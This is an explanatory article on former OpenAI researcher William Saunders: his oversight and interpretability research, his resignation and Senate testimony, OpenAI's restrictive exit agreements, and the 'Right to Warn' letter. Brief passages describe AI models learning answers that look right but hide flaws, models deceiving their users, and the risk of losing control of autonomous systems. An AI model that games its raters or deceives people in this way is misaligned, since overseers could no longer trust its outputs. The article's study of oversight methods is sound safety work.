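# William Saunders on Your Undivided Attention (June 2024): leaving OpenAI, exit agreements and the right to warn

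## The interview, and why Saunders left OpenAI (2021 to February 2024)

On 7 June 2024 the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* released an interview with William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Three days earlier, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter on the right of AI workers to warn the public about the technology they build. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit concerned with technology's effects on society, hosted the interview. The Center's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) runs 37 minutes and 47 seconds and covers what Saunders saw at OpenAI that made him leave, the company's reported efforts to silence would-be whistleblowers, and the letter's four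 principles for protecting people who speak out.

Saunders worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check directly. OpenAI, like Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models. Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who leave such a company usually remain bound by a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to reveal its non-public information. OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, even with true statements based on public information. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, often despite such pressure.

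The Center for Humane Technology introduced Saunders as a whistleblower who had quit over "systemic issues at OpenAI". He explained his reasons in more detail on another podcast in July, in the essay *Principles for the AGI Race* at the end of August, and in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September. In the essay, he wrote that he had originally planned to "mostly go quietly", so as not to cause problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying.

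### Research on checking what models do

Before OpenAI, Saunders earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and at Ought, a research non-profit. These details come from *William Saunders*, a page by METR, the AI-evaluation organisation he joined after OpenAI and has since left. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as William_S, he describes his three years at OpenAI as a series of projects that used language models to oversee other language models.

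He began with a weakness in how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If the answer is a long piece of code, or a claim that takes hours to verify, the model may learn to produce answers that look right but have flaws the raters miss. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model point out flaws for a person to confirm, reasoning that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

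The team collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 short texts, and trained models both to answer the questions and to criticise the answers. One text was a story about a quiet king who did every job himself and was thanked in the last line as "Minecraft Steve". A sample summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and a model criticised it for missing that the setting was a video game. Human raters found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques like this. They also caught the intended errors 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to fault. But models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, and the team found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew. Even a large model may therefore have relevant knowledge that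 it doesn't pass on to the person relying on it.

A critique deals only with what a model writes, and the writing may not reveal that the model is using a biased shortcut or deceiving its user. Saunders's next project therefore looked inside the model. A language model contains many small computing units, called neurons, and each responds strongly to some text and weakly to other text. Working out by hand what every neuron responds to is impractical in a network with billions of parameters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what activated the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity, and the researchers scored the explanation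 by how closely the prediction matched the actual activity. Nick Cammarata had the original idea. Saunders came up with the prediction and scoring, and led the project with Jeff Wu.

The results were modest. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The method did worse on larger models, and it showed only what a neuron's activity correlated with, not how that activity affected the rest of the model. Saunders told TechCrunch, in remarks that Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* reproduced, that the aim was to "know that we can trust what the model is doing".

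OpenAI then promoted him to manage a team of four, whose work on these missing effects led to the Transformer Debugger, an open-source tool. In *Transformer Debugger*, Mossing, Bills and colleagues (2024) describe it as a tool for finding circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. A user can ask why a small model produced one word rather than another, see which components made that word more likely and read an automatically written explanation of each. The user can also interfere with a component and see whether the output changes.

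All of these tools worked only partly, and mostly on small models or short texts. Saunders (2024) later told the Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled." The judgement is sweeping, but he had spent three years on the problem, and it fits both these limits and what OpenAI had published. In 2023 the company wrote that it had "a long way to go" before its methods could reveal dishonesty in a model.

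### The decision to leave

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which took over from the Alignment team where Saunders worked. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power (Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, July 2023). In its announcement, OpenAI described the stakes as "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" (quoted in Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*).

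In the August essay Saunders traces his doubts to an argument about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for rating how dangerous its models are. The scheme covered cyberattacks, persuasion, uncontrolled autonomous systems and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its top rating, Critical, was for systems that could endanger humanity. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to holding back any system rated High or Critical until it had reduced the risk, and the company made that commitment.

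Saunders paraphrased the executive's question from his memory of an internal discussion and did not name the executive. He acknowledges that the outcome counts in OpenAI's favour, since staff objected and the company changed its policy. It still troubled him that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had the main say on whether a model was safe enough to release and could override the Safety Advisory Group. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned, Saunders lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith. He also felt that people in power had ignored the ideas he proposed to them. He resigned on 15 February 2024.

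Saunders received the non-disparagement agreement only when he left, so it was not among his reasons for leaving, although he wrote that it "broke my trust completely and confirmed my fears". He also did not leave because of a secret, dangerous system. In August 2024 he spoke to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus reports in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about* that Saunders did not find current AI all that scary, but worried about how OpenAI or any other company would release a future product that posed major risks.

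In his best-known account of the decision, Saunders told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz in July 2024 that during his years at OpenAI he would ask himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Apollo had enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home, while the Titanic was reputed to be unsinkable and had too few lifeboats. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that when Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had safety failures of its own, Saunders replied that no new technology comes with zero risk and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". The comparison expresses a judgement about the company's priorities but adds no facts to the case against OpenAI, and the exchange about Apollo makes his demand look more moderate than the headline does.

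### What he told the Senate

Saunders made firmer charges in his September testimony, though the support for them varies widely. In the most concrete, he said that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He contrasted this with the company's public claim to take security seriously. He was in a position to know and was reporting what he had observed first-hand, but the charge rests chiefly on his word.

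His statement that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities is a judgement. He named no particular release or test that the company had cut short, and he credited it with pioneering parts of this kind of testing. Leike's resignation statement, which Fortune (2024) reported in May, supports him. Leike said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities for quite some time. Leike co-led the whole effort, which gives his view weight. He was also Saunders's co-author on both the critique and the neuron work, so the two men were close colleagues describing the same workplace.

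The best-supported claim is that the Superalignment team struggled to get resources. In posts quoted by Lawfare, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never delivered the promised share. According to Quartz's report of their account, the leadership repeatedly turned down requests for processors, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, puts the team's share at between one and two percent, often on the oldest hardware.

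Kahn's report calls for some caution because its sources are anonymous and came from a small circle, perhaps including people who later spoke under their own names. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the report. A weaker reason for caution is that OpenAI could have been planning to provide most of the 20% later, since the pledge covered four years and the team lasted less than one. Kahn also reported that OpenAI never defined how it would count the 20%. But a plan to provide most of it later is hard to reconcile with leadership repeatedly refusing requests, or with a figure as low as two percent.

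Saunders had been gone for three months when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so his explanation of their departure is partly second-hand. The exits continued through the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Jeff Wu and Steven Bills among the safety researchers who had left. Counting Leike and Saunders, four of the critique paper's seven authors had now left OpenAI.

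OpenAI answered these criticisms in general terms. It moved the team's remaining work into its wider research and set up a new safety and security committee. In its reply to the June open letter, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered, it defended its scientific approach to risk and welcomed "rigorous debate". Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving," but that he and others who had resigned doubted the company would be ready in time. He extended this forecast to the whole industry, since every developer has the same incentive to hurry. He said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself, and he asked for outside testing and legal protection for employees who speak up.

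### A standard for a responsible developer

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders sets out what a responsible decision would look like, starting from the Manhattan Project. He imagines himself as a physicist who joins to stop Hitler getting the atomic bomb and then sees one dropped on Hiroshima. He hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. From this, Saunders draws eight principles meant to hold up even for someone who is misinformed or being manipulated.

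Two of them govern decisions that carry some risk of disaster. A developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can get, and at the very least involve people with no money or power at stake. It should also impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough; ten times might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten. Saunders ranks mathematical proof as the strongest evidence, though he thinks it is unattainable for AI. The weakest is what he calls "vibes", the impression from limited use that a system is probably fine. Evidence is also weak when the developer has patched a demonstrated danger without understanding it, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

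Four more principles apply to races, which he defines as cases where a developer excuses an otherwise bad action on the grounds that the world is better off if that developer wins. Anyone who reasons this way should write down in advance the conditions for stopping, keep checking how close rivals are, weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He saw no serious attempt at any of this at OpenAI, apart from one effort that went nowhere and a clause in its charter, which he thought mostly unrealistic, about helping a competitor that got close to safe AGI first. The last two principles are to give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account, and to notice when one can no longer live up to one's own principles, in which case he thinks the safest default is to leave.

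Saunders also applies the standard to other companies, criticising Anthropic for getting a proposed oversight body removed from a California AI bill. He says openly that he fears the consequences of acting more than those of holding back, and this assumption is the standard's weak point. Someone who believes that a careless or authoritarian rival is close behind will have the opposite fear, and Saunders admits that he is afraid of an authoritarian state having this technology. He writes that he could have accepted the first atomic test because calculations had ruled out, beyond reasonable doubt, that it would ignite the atmosphere. A reader replied that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking those calculations on the day. If the reader is right, the decision to go ahead with the atomic test did not meet Saunders's standard.

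### The three-year forecast

Saunders also told the Senate that an AGI system could plausibly be built "in as little as three years", or by September 2027, though he presented this as an early possibility and said significant gaps remained. His evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal, a better result than he had achieved after training for years in high school. Marcus, who agreed with him about almost everything else, did not expect AGI within a few years. The dangers Saunders associated with AGI, such as autonomous cyberattacks and help in creating novel biological weapons, are also forecasts. For the biological risk, he pointed to o1's ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

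As of December 2026, nine months remain of the three years in Saunders's forecast. Programming, the field he chose as his example, has changed most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote this year that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, which includes nursing and construction as well as software, so AGI has not arrived by that definition. There is still time for the forecast to come true, and it looks much less bold than it did in 2024. Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, which is a narrower target than AGI and slightly later than the earliest date Saunders gave.

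## The exit agreements that kept former staff silent (February to July 2024)

Saunders gave no reason for leaving when he announced his resignation on LessWrong in spring 2024, and he answered "no comment" when someone asked for one. Another reader asked whether he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he left, adding that silence would suggest he had. In the thread that followed, *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, people noticed how many former OpenAI staff avoided this question, and guessed that they had signed a contract they couldn't mention. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) confirmed the guess in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The agreement barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

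### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in salary and largely in profit participation units. A unit gives its holder a contractual right to a share of the company's future profits, but no ownership. Employees earn the units over time and tend to regard vested units as theirs, like salary already paid. Business Insider notes that tech workers often accept lower starting pay in exchange for equity that could be worth millions.

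Departing OpenAI employees received a "general release", which is normally a promise not to sue a former employer. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the end of May 2024, reproduces the main clauses of OpenAI's version. The signer also promised to "now and forever" keep the terms secret and to make no disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

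Under the company's rules, an employee who did not sign within 60 days would lose all vested units. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

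After one former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. He could keep his units, but unless he signed, he could not take part in any future tender offer, a company-arranged opportunity for holders to sell. Because OpenAI was private, holders could not sell units on a stock exchange, and someone excluded from tender offers might wait years for any money. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity while making that equity nearly useless to someone who refused to sign.

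Signing did not remove this dependence. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), sellers had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". The company had held three rounds of sales since 2021. In at least two of them, current staff could sell up to $10 million each, while former staff could sell only up to $2 million, usually months later. Former employees who had joined a competitor sold through a separate process, which OpenAI said it needed to keep sensitive financial information from rivals.

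CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy back a former employee's stake at any time for its "fair market value". Employees had told the US tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted, so some feared that OpenAI could take them for nothing. That is probably not the most natural reading of the clause, since a unit worth nothing when granted can be worth a great deal later. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell it back for $0. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep wide discretion over buying back their equity.

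### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In a public statement that June, he wrote that the exit paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI was worth more. He told the company that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

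Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. If he left in mid-April, the 60 days would have run until mid-June, and OpenAI dropped the policy in May. That helps to reconcile OpenAI's account that it had never cancelled anybody's units with Kokotajlo's that he had given up a fortune, since he believed the money was gone when he made his choice.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also made the practice much easier to expose, because anyone who had signed would have broken the agreement by mentioning it. Piper cited Kokotajlo's public confirmation alongside the document.

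### The leaked documents and OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have".

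Four days later Vox published Piper's second investigation, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The Center for Humane Technology recommends it in the notes to Saunders's interview. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity on 10 April 2023. Those papers included the 60-day rule and let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cut the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

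Altman's signature is strong evidence that he had the clauses in front of him, but it does not prove that he read them or knew how the staff handling departures were using them. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, and his declaration accompanied a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the documents are the better evidence. They make it hard to believe that nobody at the top of the company knew about the threat to equity, whatever any one executive remembered.

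On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," the company told Vox.

### Two kinds of release

OpenAI emailed releases to former staff, and the wording varied. Saunders quoted one version in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*: "OpenAI does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, and received no equity. His email released him only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision".

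The first wording covered the whole agreement, and Saunders assumed that this included the clause keeping the agreement secret. But it stated only what OpenAI intended to do, which the company could change. The second wording was a definite release, but it left the secrecy clause in force. Schlatter wanted to say publicly that OpenAI had released him, then realised that he still could not reveal he had been bound in the first place. He asked OpenAI for permission and got it. He suspected that the secrecy clause had kept others silent too.

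OpenAI told Beth Barnes, who had left the company and become head of research at METR, that it would release her from the named clauses in the general release and that it "does not intend to enforce" similar clauses in other documents she had signed. She pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

These doubts made it hard to tell how many people were still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at the time only five had publicly said they were released. It asked former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. The figure of 500 is closer to an upper limit, since several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Piper later wrote that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the contract. Apart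 from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, and people who had signed earlier could get a release by asking.

In June, Saunders complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had still not clarified whether it would bar people who disparaged it from ever selling their equity. A spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been offered the same price in the past, regardless of what they had signed. This did not settle who counted as eligible or how much each person could sell.

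OpenAI told staff later in June that current and former employees would take part equally. In the next large sale, that December, they nearly did. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported that each eligible person could offer up to $10 million of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank. If people offered more than SoftBank wanted, current staff had priority, and former staff could be sure of selling only $2 million. OpenAI had also dropped its penalties for people who had joined competitors. In the October 2025 sale, the limit was $30 million and former employees again took part (Augment, *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, 2026). Former staff could now get their money much more easily, but the higher limits did not settle whether OpenAI could shut out a critic, as Saunders had asked.

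### What else kept people quiet

Barnes doubted that the non-disparagement clause was the main reason for the silence. She had sold her equity in 2023 and could not remember worrying about financial penalties for criticism. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue someone for a true statement. Yet she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside small circles of people they trusted.

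Barnes thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they already cover criticism based on what an insider saw at work, which is usually the most valuable kind. The non-disparagement clause matters only for other criticism. She also pointed out that companies can use informal power against critics by becoming less willing to collaborate with them, enforcing secrecy rules more strictly, or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Finally, many researchers want outsiders to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

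Former staff became free to criticise OpenAI in May, but few gave detailed accounts of particular incidents, as one would expect if confidentiality was the stronger restraint. Saunders had planned to leave quietly because he did not want to cause problems for colleagues, which was another of the informal pressures.

However, Barnes was less exposed to the clause than many others because she had already sold her units, while Kokotajlo had most of his family's wealth at stake. Her argument also leaves out that the secrecy clause could mislead people. As long as nobody could mention the agreement, outsiders and current employees could take the silence of former employees as a sign that they had little to complain about. One employee who resigned in June wrote on OpenAI's internal Slack that the news about equity had left him "shocked and angered", according to messages that CNBC saw.

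The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, shows how a company could discourage dissent without any such clause. Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign spies, especially China's, from stealing its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

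OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Some months earlier he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, and the company objected to a line in it about preparing for AGI in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the confidential material, that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments, and that the date was already public. In July, a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI fired him without seeing the company's records. Still, an employee who heard his account would have had good reason to hesitate before writing to the board.

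Nearly $1 million of Aschenbrenner's equity was close to vesting when he left. OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Signing would have gained him money that was not yet his, whereas most departing staff were asked to give up their right to criticise OpenAI to keep what they had already earned.

### Whether the agreements were legal

That difference matters because, in US contract law, a promise generally binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, and letting people keep what they already own may not count. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Barnes's own legal advice was that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable. But few people will risk millions of dollars to find out, so even an unenforceable clause can keep them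 quiet.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together, had already ruled on similar terms. In McLaren Macomb, a February 2023 case about a Michigan hospital, it decided that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance that requires broad silence about the employer and the agreement itself. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 but did not decide whether the board's wider reasoning was right. The ruling might not have helped Saunders, because he had managed a team of four and the law it applied does not cover supervisors.

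In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They relied on a rule that forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In a letter to Altman that August, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) quoted their four allegations. The group alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC and that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law and give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The group wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, so that other companies would not impose a "code of silence".

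On 31 July, OpenAI told five senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, told them so in May and written to them again in July. Its employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. In a letter, Senator Warren's office asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. This was the right question because the complaint concerned the contracts. The SEC investigates in private and does not have to explain what it does with a complaint.

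### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. People were under much less pressure to sign than at OpenAI, because refusing did not threaten equity they had already earned. The agreements could still discourage criticism, and McCandlish conceded that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission.

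## The "Right to Warn" letter and the dispute over it (June 2024)

By June 2024 OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses, but its confidentiality agreements were still in force. On 4 June Saunders and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt with both. They asked every frontier AI company to let its staff warn outsiders about the risks of its systems and, as a last resort, reveal confidential information in doing so.

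### The argument

The signatories write that they believe AI could bring unprecedented benefits. The risks they list range from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to losing control of autonomous systems, which could end in human extinction. Their argument doesn't depend on which of these risks a reader takes most seriously. It starts from the fact that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

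AI companies also had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signatories did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this. OpenAI had the best-known such structure, a non-profit board that controlled a for-profit company. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But their confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company, which may be failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower protection gives employees little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks break no law. An engineer can expect some protection for reporting that a company falsified its accounts, but may have none for reporting that it rushed its tests for dangerous capabilities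 if no law required the tests. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point in an article for CNN. The signatories conclude that the companies should promise to let their staff speak and should not punish them for it.

The letter's conclusion is harder to accept than its premises. If a company's incentives make it unreliable about sharing information, they also make it unreliable about keeping a promise not to punish people who share it. In his companion essay, Saunders calls the proposals "principles, not laws", meant to show the direction laws and company policies should take. He adds that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly respecting them. This is a reasonable answer, because people who suffer retaliation know about it, which makes a promise about retaliation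 easier to check than one about safety testing. In his Senate testimony that September, Saunders went further and called for an independent oversight organisation and compulsory transparency. He reprinted the letter as an appendix.

The signatories accuse no company by name and describe no incident. The Center for Humane Technology went further in its notes to the interview with Saunders, describing the letter as "accusing the industry's leading companies of prioritizing profits over safety". It also connected the letter with the departures of Sutskever and Leike and with OpenAI's treatment of would-be whistleblowers. The episode thus presented the case for a right to warn largely through OpenAI's conduct, whereas the letter's argument rests on incentives that every frontier AI company shares and would apply even to a company that had so far behaved well.

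### Who signed

Seven of the thirteen signatories were former OpenAI employees, and four still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The former OpenAI employees who gave their names were Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

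The anonymous signatures are some evidence of the fear of retaliation that the letter describes, though thirteen signatories are a small sample of the industry's thousands of workers. Ziegler, one of the organisers, said he had not been afraid to speak up internally when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. He worried that companies had strong incentives to "barrel ahead without adequate caution". He left before ChatGPT was released, so his experience is a poor guide to what it was like to disagree there in 2024.

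Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign under his own name. He said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before, and no particular criticism of how either treated whistleblowers. He signed because he believed that companies trying to build AGI must show they deserve public trust, and that a strong right to blow the whistle was a key first step. He also wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. His reasoning fits the letter's argument better than a grievance would have, because whistleblower protections are most useful if they exist before anyone needs them.

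### The four principles

Saunders explains the principles by first defining three kinds of information an employee might reveal. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could in the future. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are details of how a company's internal systems work that would help someone copy them elsewhere and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public. It includes trade secrets, but also internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage.

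| Principle | Information | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Anyone |
| Second | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, through an anonymous process |
| Third | Confidential information related to a concern, without trade secrets | The public, as well as the board, regulators and an independent organisation |
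| Fourth | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, if other processes have failed or no adequate process exists |

The first principle rules out agreements not to criticise the company, and retaliation through an employee's vested equity. As published in the letter, it protects only "risk-related" criticism, while the version in Saunders's essay covers any criticism of the company. The difference matters because a complaint that an exit agreement is unfair, or that a chief executive misled the board, is not in itself an argument that an AI system could cause harm. A company could suppress such complaints and still keep to the published wording. Saunders may not have intended the difference, since his own comments on the principle mostly concern risk.

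Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to report concerns. Saunders thinks a company's leaders have an incentive to play down problems that could embarrass them, so he wants each report to reach someone outside the company at the same time as the board. In his example, an imaginary company called AICorp sends reports to every director, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. He contrasts this with a phone line to a single director, who can tell who is calling and can bury the report. The independent organisation would have to keep the details secret, but it could announce that it had received several concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

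The third principle calls for a "culture of open criticism". Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee bound by a typical confidentiality agreement could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works. He would like companies to encourage their staff to post regularly about progress on safety, including what is going badly. He considers this encouragement worthless if managers quietly reprimand anyone who posts something negative. He also objects to a company firing someone for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information.

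To illustrate the fourth and most disputed principle, Saunders invents an AICorp employee called Eve. She reports a concern through the company's anonymous process. AICorp's policy gives it 30 days to reply and explain how it will address the concern. After 30 days without a reply, Eve talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. Saunders thinks she has acted properly and AICorp should not punish her.

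He also describes what the principles do not protect. In one version, Eve ignores the reporting process and posts a rant on Twitter that gives away intellectual property. In another, she uses the company's invitation to discuss safety work to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she is building. In a third case, an employee puts unrelated trade secrets into a whistleblower form, hoping that someone will leak them.

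Eve's case is easy because AICorp missed its own deadline. It would be harder if the company had replied on the 29th day with a plan she thought inadequate. The signatories do not define when a process has "failed", and Saunders acknowledges that any real scheme would need further details. He says companies should avoid retaliating against people who publicly claim the process has failed, which in practice leaves the first judgement to the employee. The letter also allows employees to go public for as long as no adequate process exists, so the fourth principle would apply immediately to a company that had not yet built one, without the safeguards in Eve's story.

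### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said in an official statement that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google declined to comment.

The hotline met part of the second principle. The committee could not serve as the independent organisation the signatories wanted, because members of OpenAI's board and its own safety leaders ran it. The statement also did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles. OpenAI and other companies have had a mixed record of adopting them since.

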